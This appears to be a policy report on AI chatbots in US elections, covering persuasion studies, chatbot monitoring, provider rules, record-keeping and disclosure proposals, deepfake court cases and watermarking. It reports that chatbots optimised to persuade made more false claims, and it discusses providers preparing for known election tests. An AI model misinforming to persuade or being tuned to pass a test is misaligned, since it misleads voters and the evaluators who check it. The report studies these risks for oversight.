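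Voters can also steer a chatbot deliberately. A New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. When it declined, she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the mayor, Karen Bass, over another candidate on the left. In Georgia, ChatGPT at first resisted telling Chris Johnson which candidate was the most libertarian, but it named one after he told it to go by their voting records.

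Neither voter was deceived, since both had told the chatbot what they valued. In the same article, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, raises the concern that chatbots tend to mirror users' biases when they describe candidates. That would make their answers less likely to win anyone over, but also less likely to correct a mistaken belief.

The phrasing of a question can affect a chatbot's answer as much as who is asking. A reporter for the news site NOTUS asked ChatGPT about the record on crime of Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, and it gave both critics' and supporters' arguments. When the reporter asked whether moderate Republicans should support Cooper, ChatGPT called him "a poor fit".

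### How far chatbots can move voters

Two large studies published in 2025 show that a chatbot can change political views when someone instructs it to. In the first, about two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

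The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect earlier studies measured for video advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on voters who opposed the model's candidate was about 10 points. A four-point shift on a rating scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote. Most partisans who warm slightly to the other side still vote as before.

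The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones.

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science*. It involved nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. The researchers tested nineteen models on 707 political issues to find out what makes a model more persuasive. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. A 51 percent increase would turn a 6-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 9 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual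 and using a larger model mattered less.

The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, because they worked by putting more factual claims into the conversation. A campaign that optimised a chatbot only for persuasion would tend to get one that misinformed people, even if nobody had told it to lie.

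In both studies, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the effects do not measure how ordinary chatbot use, such as asking ChatGPT about a ballot measure, influences elections. Participants also agreed to take part and read what the model wrote, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its bot. The results show what a deployer could do with a system prompt that voters never see.

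*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested a chatbot built to inform voters, with a different result. California voters received either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures or a traditional digital version of the guide. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. The chatbot also made it easier for less-informed participants to get information. But it had no clear effect on whether people reported voting or on how they voted.

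BallotBot relied on official material, so its results may not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot that searches the whole web. The British study gives some reassurance, because people in its randomised trial who researched political questions with conversational AI gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves. Better knowledge may benefit voters even when it changes no votes, since many want reasons for a choice they were already likely to make.

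### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political groups have started trying to influence chatbots' answers through the sources the chatbots use. NOTUS reports that American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates, now publishes its findings in a form that chatbots can easily search. Campaign strategists advise candidates to put plainly written biographies and policy positions on their websites. Two former analytics chiefs from Harris's campaign built the Caucus AI tool to track several chatbots' answers about candidates in each state and the sources used in those answers.

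So far this influence looks modest. Innovating for the Public Good counted 1.57 million citations in the chatbot answers it collected, of which 4.6 percent were to campaign websites and 17 percent to local and regional news. In October, however, chatbots cited social media much less, and campaign websites received about two and a half times as many citations as all social platforms combined. On questions built around attacks on Democratic candidates, partisan outlets supplied 8.3 percent of citations.

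Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University quoted in the Inquirer, thinks current tools probably favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Broadcasting also favours well-known candidates, but a lesser-known rival can request equal time when an opponent appears for free. With chatbots, the lesser-known candidate's best response is to publish more.

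Sponsor identification rules would not cover a group that publishes research for chatbots to find, even if Congress extended the rules to AI companies, because the group does not pay the chatbot's provider.

### The companies' own rules

OpenAI publishes the most detailed election rules of the large providers. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it says it will not run political advertisements on its platform "this cycle", which is the opposite of what the reasonable access rule requires of broadcasters. OpenAI also forbids using its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use them for internal briefings, translation, everyday writing and administration.

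ChatGPT now answers voting questions with data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. Its answers include links to official sources. After polls close, ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI announced on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, that the Democracy Works service was live in the United States, so it came too late to help people register in states whose deadlines had passed.

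Anthropic's rules focus more on deception than on campaigning. Its usage policy bars deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting. In its tests, Anthropic counts requests to create campaign content as legitimate, while OpenAI's rule would bar such content if a campaign used it at scale. When users ask about voter registration or polling places on Claude's website, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. States United recommends this design to other companies, because a banner outside the answer is useful even when the answer is wrong.

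However, the banner appears on Anthropic's own site, so a newspaper or state party that builds a product on Claude would have to add its own banner. Anthropic's neutrality instructions are also in the system prompt for its website, and they do not necessarily apply to other products built on the model.

Google has mostly relied on limiting what its products say. On about 2 February 2026, according to States United, its AI search feature began replacing written answers to election questions with a list of links, though it briefly went back to summaries on some days. The written answers had averaged 225 words, while the new format had nine words of standard text. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the list did not show which one was official. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, its answer mentioned accuracy and making AI search more profitable. A model's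 explanation of its maker's decisions is weak evidence of the motive, so the profit motive needs confirmation from Google.

The other companies' election rules are mainly in their advertising policies. Microsoft does not accept advertisements for candidates, parties or ballot measures. Meta sells political advertising in most of the United States, but in November 2023 it barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools to make their ads. Neither rule covers how Copilot or Meta AI answers voters' questions about candidates.

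Musk's company has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Twitter banned political advertisements in 2019 but began accepting them again in the United States in 2023, after Musk bought it and renamed it X. X and Grok now belong to the same group. X needed no public consultation or regulator's approval to reverse the ban, and any of the other companies could change its election rules in the same way.

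## Record-keeping rules for AI providers

An AI provider can change how its chatbot answers questions about candidates without telling anyone, and voters may never find out. A television station that sells time to a political group must post the sale in its political file. Requiring a similar file from AI providers would be the most modest broadcast rule to adapt, because it would not dictate any answer.

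The FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022) explains that the political file helps rival candidates claim equal time and lets the public check on stations and see who sponsors political messages. AI providers owe candidates no airtime, so only the benefit to the public would apply to them. A delay of a few days in posting records would matter less than it does in broadcasting, but a record posted after election day would be of little use to voters.

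### Five possible records

Paid political placements are the nearest equivalent to what stations log. Providers would have few to log at present, because several refuse political advertising. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar ads for or against candidates, parties and public policies, and even ads that encourage voting. They also bar government bodies from advertising, so a county election office cannot pay to remind ChatGPT users of a registration deadline.

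A file would still have some value under such a ban if it included rejected requests, as a station's does. If OpenAI rejected an environmental group's ad about a climate bill but ran an energy company's ad about the same bill, readers could see the difference by comparing the two entries. OpenAI reviews most ads automatically and admits that some prohibited ones may get through, so the file should also include those that ran by mistake. Without a file, outsiders have to work from samples. SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking ChatGPT ads, measured how often ads appeared with prompts about news and politics. But according to Search Engine Journal, many of those prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the category's leading advertiser was a direct mail company.

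Changes to election-related system prompts and policies matter more, because one rewritten sentence can alter the answers that millions of people receive. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Metaxa and Engler point out that other companies disclose such changes inconsistently. A log would have to cover filters and retraining as well as prompts, or a company could avoid logging a change by making it in a filter instead of the prompt.

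Providers could also file the results of their own election tests. A score is hard to interpret without the questions, the grading method, the date, the language and the version of the product. For example, Sonnet 4.6 did far better in Anthropic's election test than in ISD's because the two tests measured different things.

Only the provider can supply aggregate counts of election questions and refusals. For example, a company might report that in one week it received 40,000 questions about voting in Arizona and declined 3 percent of those in English and 12 percent of those in Spanish. Election officials could see from the gap where voters needed help. But the company would have to decide which questions were about elections, and Facebook's difficulty recognising political advertisements suggests that the company would make many mistakes. A provider could also keep its refusal rate low by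 answering questions it should have declined.

Finally, providers could keep a record of the action they take against accounts used for campaigning or deception. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post finding that 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions in their campaign finance filings. The filings cannot show whether the campaigns kept to the internal uses that OpenAI allows, and the public does not know whether OpenAI closed any of the accounts. OpenAI publishes reports on influence operations it has removed, but it chooses which cases to describe.

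A fuller record would count the accounts a provider restricted, grouped by the rule each account broke and the action the provider took. The record should not name a campaign until the campaign has had a chance to appeal, because a mistaken accusation of deception in the last week of a race could do more harm than the misuse itself.

### A station's entry rewritten

To see how well the broadcast format fits, suppose that the imaginary Lakeside Families Fund, which spent $14,400 on television spots about the Senate candidate Jane Roe, instead spends that money with an AI provider that accepts political advertising. The provider also changes its system prompt that week. The first seven rows of the table follow what the U.S. Code requires in a station's record, and the last two are additions.

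| Field | Paid placement | System-prompt change |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected | Accepted in part, 3 October; not shown in conversations about a user's own illness | Approved 3 October |
| Rate | $18 per thousand displays, $14,400 in total | None |
| Date and time | 7 to 16 October, 800,000 displays | In force from 9 a.m. on 7 October |
| Class of time | Below answers about health care, for users in Roe's state | Website and phone app, all US users; not the developer interface |
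| Candidate, election or issue | Jane Roe, US Senate; November general election; Medicare bill | All candidates in the November general election |
| Buyer and contact | Lakeside Families Fund, with a named person's address and telephone number | The provider's election policy team, with a contact address |
| Officers or directors | The president, the treasurer and three other directors | The executive who approved the change |
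| Content (added) | A copy of the advertisement and the page it links to | Old: "Summarise each candidate's positions." New: "Do not summarise candidates' positions. Link to their websites." |
| Audience or effect (added) | The buyer asked for users over 60 | Refusals on 200 fixed questions about candidates rose from 4 to 61 percent |

The broadcast record-keeping rules need little adaptation for advertisements. There is even a precedent for accepting a request in part, since a blank request form in the FCC public files lets a station do so and attach an explanation. The main improvement on the broadcast file is the inclusion of a copy of the advertisement.

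The system-prompt change fits this record badly. No outsider bought anything, so the rate is empty and the buyer's line names the provider. Nearly all the useful information is in the two added rows, which show what changed and how much difference it made. A better model is a software changelog, with dated entries showing the old and new versions. Providers could reasonably object to publishing every line of the prompt, because instructions for detecting deceptive users could help those users avoid detection. They could withhold such lines if the entry noted the omission.

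The entry would also cover only the provider's own products. If Roe's opponent built a chatbot on the provider's model, the campaign would write that chatbot's system prompt, and publishing it would expose the campaign's strategy to its rivals. Voters who used the chatbot would gain more from learning who ran it than from reading its system prompt.

### Why not keep the conversations

For a more complete record, the law could require providers to keep conversations about elections for two years, as stations keep their political files. But those files contain information about people who paid to address the public, whereas the conversations would mostly contain information about voters, including those who upload a ballot and ask a chatbot how to fill it in.

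The secret ballot protects people from bribery and intimidation because nobody else can check how they voted. A stored conversation about a ballot could give an employer, a relative or an official good evidence of how someone meant to vote. Removing users' names would not be enough to protect them, because people mention their town, job and family when they explain what they want from a candidate. A legal duty to keep records would also preserve conversations that now disappear, such as those of people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

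The conversations would also be poor evidence. If a chatbot describes a candidate warmly to one voter and coolly to another, the difference could come from bias, chance, or what each voter had said. Metaxa and Engler add that many chatbots now remember facts about a user between conversations. To explain the two answers, an investigator would also need both users' stored memories, and collecting those would be more intrusive than reading the conversations.

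Even without a mandatory archive, researchers can learn something from users' conversations. Appel mentions data donation, in which users volunteer their own records, and recommends that companies aggregate user data before sharing it. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical voters, so donated conversations are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

### Testing from outside

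Researchers can compare answers more reliably by writing the questions themselves and putting the same ones to a model repeatedly. This method uses no voters' conversations and makes changes in the answers easier to interpret. Sarah Cen and colleagues used it in the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. Fortune reported that Cen sees the work as part of an older argument about political fairness in radio and print.

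The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some versions added an instruction, such as to explain the reasoning, and others added an identity, such as "I am a Republican". Eight of the twelve models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had no internet access. Three more were models from that group with a search tool added, and the last was Perplexity's, which had internet access. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* puts the total at more than 16 million responses.

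The team separated questions whose answers the news should not affect, such as what a candidate did before 2024, from questions whose answers it might, such as who voters trusted on the economy. They also included a few math and medical questions to detect changes unrelated to elections. To compare millions of answers, they used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to the same question. A score of 0 meant that the two representations matched, and higher scores meant that the answer was further from the average.

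The models without internet access changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The team could explain only the last change, which came when OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another. Most of the changes were small. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about the vote by gender by saying that an accurate prediction was not possible, and afterwards it typically began with an apology. A more noticeable change came on 25 September, when Claude's answer about the vote by income added that lower-income voters might lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. The day before, it had declined to predict anything.

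The unexplained dates show the limits of outside testing. Several Claude and GPT models changed on 3 September, although rival companies make them and the researchers had asked Anthropic for a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies may have changed something on the same day, or the cause may have been in the researchers' set-up. A provider's dated log would help settle the question. This is the best argument for combining provider logs with outside tests, because the tests can catch changes missing from the logs and the logs can explain changes found by the tests.

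The effect of a stated identity varied between models, and GPT-4o was particularly sensitive to party. When asked about health care as an issue on 11 August, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar points to a Democrat and a Republican, but it told the Republican more about market-based reforms and told the Democrat about progressive support for Medicare for All. Both answers could be accurate. A provider's own record would probably not show this kind of variation, because it can occur without any instruction to cause it.

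The study also shows why a count of refusals would be incomplete. Many models declined to predict the winner, but the researchers also asked them how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer exit-poll questions. They used the answers to work out which candidate's supporters each model treated as most typical. GPT-4o's answers about education and climate change implied an electorate closer to Harris's supporters, while its answers about the federal government implied one closer to Trump's. If OpenAI had logged only the refusals to pick a winner, its records would have left out the contradictory forecasts implied by these other answers.

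The researchers used developer interfaces instead of the chatbots that voters see. The consumer products limited how many questions a user could ask and adapted to previous chats, so the team would have needed new accounts every day. To save money, the team also cut answers off after about a hundred words, which distorted some results for the models with search. A provider could make its consumer product easier to test by giving approved researchers accounts with no memory and a high question limit.

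### Continuous monitoring

Cen's team stopped a week after the election. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that keeps running. It asks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, so a refusal probably reflects the subject rather than the tone of the request. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

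The system also found unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 refused much more material about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. The researchers present these as leads for further investigation. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI could have caused the same result by adjusting a safety filter for some other reason.

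Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, and Engler built on it in their August 2026 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argue that occasional audits of AI models are inadequate because the models change, their answers disappear, other software surrounds them, and they adapt to the user. For example, a researcher in December cannot recreate what a chatbot told voters in October. Metaxa and Engler therefore call for permanent systems that question many models daily or weekly and keep the answers. They ask companies to make this cheaper, foundations and universities to share the infrastructure, and a future administration to fund it through the National Science Foundation.

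Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question fifteen to twenty-five times. If a model gives a wrong deadline one time in ten, a single attempt will probably miss the error, but twenty attempts have about an 88 percent chance of catching it. Repetition adds to the cost, though perhaps by less than it seems. Cen's team spent $33,482 and used $11,300 in free credits, which comes to less than a third of a cent per response. At that rate, running ISD's 2,400 prompts twenty times a week for a year would produce about 2.5 million answers for roughly $7,000. Longer answers with live web search might cost ten times as much, and people would still have to keep the correct answers up to date, but a foundation or a university could afford this.

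Researchers' access is a harder problem. OpenAI and Google gave Cen's team credits, but Anthropic and Perplexity did not. Metaxa and Engler doubt that companies will reliably help researchers who may embarrass them, and want Congress to protect those researchers from lawsuits over legitimate testing, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Appel notes that scholars first asked for this protection to study social media.

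### What the law and the companies already provide

The European Union comes closest to requiring such records. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, including evaluation results, and to give regulators this documentation on request. Providers must also give technical information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, treats harmful manipulation as one such risk. Metaxa and Engler think this could include manipulating a model's political answers. But the public sees little of this documentation, and providers do not have to include changes in how a model handles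 an election.

The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks, including those to elections. It covers AI answers most clearly when they appear inside a search engine such as Google's. Its coverage of standalone chatbots is less certain, for the reason Abiri gave. Appel cites scholars who want to extend the Act's rules, including those on independent audits, to generative AI.

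American law requires much less. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review of state legislation that found proposals on election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted law. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but it focuses on catastrophic risks. Washington State's advertising records law applies to anyone who sells political advertisements, so it would probably cover a provider that sold them there. States have had more room to add rules since the midterms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Democrats win Congress* that the result disrupted Republican plans to override state AI laws.

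AI providers already voluntarily publish some material that overlaps with the five records. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps and has released the software it uses to test Claude for political even-handedness. OpenAI publishes dated advertising policies. These documents usually give the current rule, which is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the rule was in October. Metaxa and Engler cite a Stanford index that found AI companies becoming less transparent overall.

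### Cost, gaming and pressure

Any new filing duty costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Open-weight developers, who release models that anyone can download and run, could not meet some duties at all. They never see users' questions, so they cannot count them, and they do not write the system prompts that other people use. The duty should therefore fall on whoever runs a chatbot for the public, and only above a certain number of users. The Honest Ads Act's threshold of 50 million monthly viewers would exempt almost all companies except the largest. A popular service that ran someone else's open model would have to keep records, but the model's developer would not.

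Providers could also prepare for a known test, as Microsoft's response to NPR suggests. Some of this preparation would help voters, such as making sure that a chatbot knows every state's registration deadline. But a company could also polish its answers about the candidates in the test without improving its answers about others. Testers can publish one part of the probe set to track changes over time, and keep another part secret and replace it regularly. If a chatbot gets 95 percent of the public questions right but only 75 percent of equally difficult secret ones, its maker has probably prepared for the test.

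The objection about political pressure is more serious. In 2026 the FCC's inquiry into *The View* began partly with a question about a station's political file. Officials could use a log of prompt changes to find decisions to attack, and refusal counts to find subjects to complain about. Governments already try to influence AI models' answers. Dai and colleagues cite the Trump administration's July 2025 policy that federal agencies should buy only models that are "ideologically neutral", and China's requirement that AI output reflect socialist values. A company that wants federal contracts might avoid making a sensible correction to an answer about the president because the correction would appear in a public log.

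Defenders of a log can reply that officials can already apply pressure without one by asking a chatbot a question and complaining about the answer. Without a log, the public also has no way to learn that a company has given in. A rule could reduce the danger by limiting entries to facts, giving no agency the power to order a different answer, and having a body outside the government keep the log. It could also require companies to record any request from an official that led to a change, such as a governor's office asking a provider to stop discussing a ballot measure. Companies might leave out such requests, as stations left out the names of officers, but they would face a legal risk for false entries that they do not now face for staying silent.

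## Disclosure rules for AI providers

A log of prompt changes would mostly help researchers and officials, because few voters would read one. Sponsor identification reaches voters directly, since a station names the sponsor on air. A similar notice from a chatbot could tell users that they are talking to a machine, that AI made a picture or recording, that someone paid for an answer or instructed the chatbot to give it, or where the information came from.

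### Who could tell voters

The deployer is best placed to disclose that a speaker is a machine. People who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, but a voter who gets a text message from "Katie at the Roe campaign" may not. The provider usually can't see what name a campaign has given the bot, though it can use its terms of use to require the campaign to include a notice.

A campaign knows how it made its advertisements, so it is the obvious party to put a visible label on AI-made pictures and recordings. An AI provider doesn't know whether a user will broadcast a generated picture of a senator or delete it, but it can put a hidden mark in every picture its model makes.

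Whoever takes the money or writes the instructions should disclose them. The provider should disclose payment for an advertisement inside ChatGPT, and a campaign should disclose the system prompt it wrote for a chatbot on its candidate's website.

The company that connects a model to a search engine or a set of documents is responsible for disclosing sources, because its software can identify the pages it retrieved. Source disclosure may be the most useful kind for voters. Someone who learns that a claim about a candidate came from her opponent's website can discount it, but a notice that AI wrote the answer doesn't show whose claim it is. A model that answers from its training alone can't list its sources, because training blends a vast number of documents. American legislators have concentrated on bots and AI-made pictures and paid little attention to sources.

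### California's bot law and the federal proposals

California's bot disclosure law passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. The law bars people from using a bot online to influence a vote or a sale if they hide that it is a bot in order to deceive someone in California. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot complies. The law places the duty on the person using the bot and expressly places no duty on the companies that host it.

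The law fits the fake social media accounts of 2016 better than today's chatbots. ChatGPT openly identifies itself as AI, so it complies even when its answer about a candidate is wrong. If an operator hides the fact that an account is a bot, a prosecutor has to prove that the operator meant to mislead people about both the bot's identity and the content of its message.

In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. In February, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-cloned voices. In July, it proposed a rule that would have required stations to ask each buyer of a political advertisement whether it contained AI-generated content and, if so, to announce this on air and record it in the political file.

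The FCC's proposed rule would have imposed a duty to ask, like the one it had adopted for programmes from foreign governments. Its main weakness was that it did not cover online advertisements. Carr, then a commissioner, objected that viewers would see a warning on a television advertisement but not on the same advertisement online, and might conclude that the online version was genuine. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, argued that the FCC was intruding on his agency's territory. The FCC never adopted the rule, and Carr, who had voted against proposing it, became chairman in January 2025.

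In September 2024 the FEC declined a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen for a rule against deceptive AI advertisements. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads an existing law. Federal law already bars candidates from fraudulently posing as a rival's campaign in a way that damages the rival, and the FEC said this applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The interpretation does not require labels on AI advertisements. The ban applies only to candidates and their agents, so it would not cover an independent group that faked a senator's voice.

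Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* describes an absence of federal rules on AI in elections. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown introduced a bill that would require simulated or altered video and audio of candidates to carry a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol modelled on the copyright sign. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

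### State laws and *Kohls v. Bonta*

States have been much more active. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 of them passed laws that ban deceptive AI-made election content or require campaigns and others to disclose it, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). Most apply only for a period of 30 to 120 days before an election, and nearly all cover only "materially deceptive" content.

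California's version led to the most important ruling. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. One of them, AB 2839, let anyone who received deceptive AI content about a candidate sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Kohls sued the same day, and two weeks later Judge John Mendez blocked the law, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported.

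Mendez made the decision final in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He applied strict scrutiny because the law covered harmful falsehoods about candidates but not flattering ones, and treated some speakers more leniently than others. The law failed that test because California had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing defamation laws were inadequate. He suggested that a law limited to provable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting might survive.

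California also argued that its disclaimer was a disclosure rule like those courts allow in campaign finance, and so should face a less strict test. Mendez disagreed, holding that even a law that only requires transparency faces strict scrutiny if it makes people add words to non-commercial speech. The required text would often have filled the screen, and he concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He rejected California's offer to drop the size requirement because the remaining law would have required labels on satire but not on videos meant to deceive.

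California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' appeal brief of March 2026 concerns the other law, AB 2655, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down too.

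A judge struck down Hawaii's law on deceptive election deepfakes for similar reasons on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Distributors could avoid liability only by citing the original footage and showing a disclaimer throughout the video, in letters at least as large as any other text. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching voters to spot deepfakes would help, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The judge answered that a state may not sacrifice speech to save money. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess how much a video risked harming a candidate's prospects.

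Both cases involved the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, but a Montana case makes it less likely that courts would uphold labels on serious campaign advertising. The state's 2025 law applies in the last 60 days before an election, and the Montana Legislature justified it by comparing a deepfake to a video that someone records under threat. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred officials from enforcing the law against a political committee and Dan Bartel, a former legislator who coordinates the committee's advertisements for legislative races. Her order protects only those two. However, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026) notes that the law required disclaimers on negative advertisements, and an exemption for satire would not remove that requirement.

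New Mexico's law faces a similar challenge. In an August 2026 motion, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group that also represented the Babylon Bee in Hawaii, objected to the law's "government-scripted disclaimer".

These are trial court decisions, and other judges may disagree. Washington's Supreme Court applied less strict tests in the Meta case, but the law there required Meta to open its files and did not require speakers to change their message. A disclosure rule for AI providers probably has a better chance in court the less it affects the message.

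### How often campaigns use AI and disclose it

Gueorguieva and colleagues produced the first broad measurement in November 2026. They collected material from the campaign websites, X posts and archived emails of 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to assess the text and GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to assess the images.

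The tools flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images. AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for state legislatures. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, whose scores were about 20 percent lower.

Campaigns almost never disclosed AI-made content. The researchers searched the website text for disclosures and found one, a statement that the site contained AI-made content, but it didn't identify which parts. They also checked 505 posts on X whose images the model had flagged and found no label from either the candidate or X.

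The image results are less reliable than the text results. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-made. Most of its errors were missed AI images, but it also wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images (5.2 percent of the whole sample), or roughly one in ten. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1 percent of campaign photographs even if none were AI-made. Campaign photographs may be easier to judge than the test images, but some of the 505 unlabelled pictures were probably genuine, with nothing to disclose. For the text results, independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely flags human writing.

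Even where campaigns did use AI, omitting a label was mostly legal, since state laws cover deceptive content. The researchers did not try to judge whether the content was deceptive. They also left out video, the format that worries legislators most, and their data stop before the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that about $80 million was spent on broadcast advertisements made with AI in that cycle.

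Candidates who ran under a state AI law did not use measurably less AI overall. Federal candidates used slightly less, but the researchers warn that this does not show the laws caused the difference.

The researchers learned little more from spending reports. They found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for outreach and logistics, and detected no AI content from about half of them. Only four had paid for tools that generate images or graphics, and free tools do not appear in the reports. The researchers want campaigns to itemise what they spend on AI and what they used it for, which would give the public a record without adding a disclaimer to any advertisement.

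### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels affect how people judge a message, but not always as legislators hope. In a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, which Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. Because the label hurts the campaign that complies, honest candidates have a reason to avoid AI or leave out the label.

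The penalty also extends to accurate material. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people in the United States and Britain rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. A voter who distrusts everything labeled as AI-generated will also distrust a correct translation of a registration deadline.

In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested whether labeling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Most participants who saw a label attributing the text to AI believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. A notice that a campaign's chatbot is a machine is worth having for honesty's sake, but it probably won't do much to weaken the chatbot's influence.

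### Marks that providers add

Providers can mark AI content without a visible label. They can attach metadata, a signed record inside the file that identifies the tool used and the time of creation. A 2024 Colorado law requires such metadata on deepfakes. Providers can also embed a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see.

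A text watermark uses a secret key to make a model favour certain words when it has several reasonable options for the next one. Suppose favoured words would appear half the time by chance, and the watermark raises this to 70 percent. A marked passage of 200 words would contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A ten-word slogan would contain about seven instead of five, which often happens by chance. The method therefore works poorly on short answers. It also works poorly on facts such as an election date, because they leave the model little choice of words.

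The marks differ in how well they survive copying.

| What someone does | Metadata | Image watermark | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the original file | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Uploads it to a site that recompresses files | Often lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives if the wording stays the same |
| Edits heavily, paraphrases or translates | Often lost | Weaker or lost | Mostly lost |

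Marks are most useful for content from people who aren't trying to hide anything. Someone determined to deceive can remove many marks or use an open-weight model that adds none, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Marks help voters only if a platform reads them and shows the result, as Instagram does for images from certain AI editing tools.

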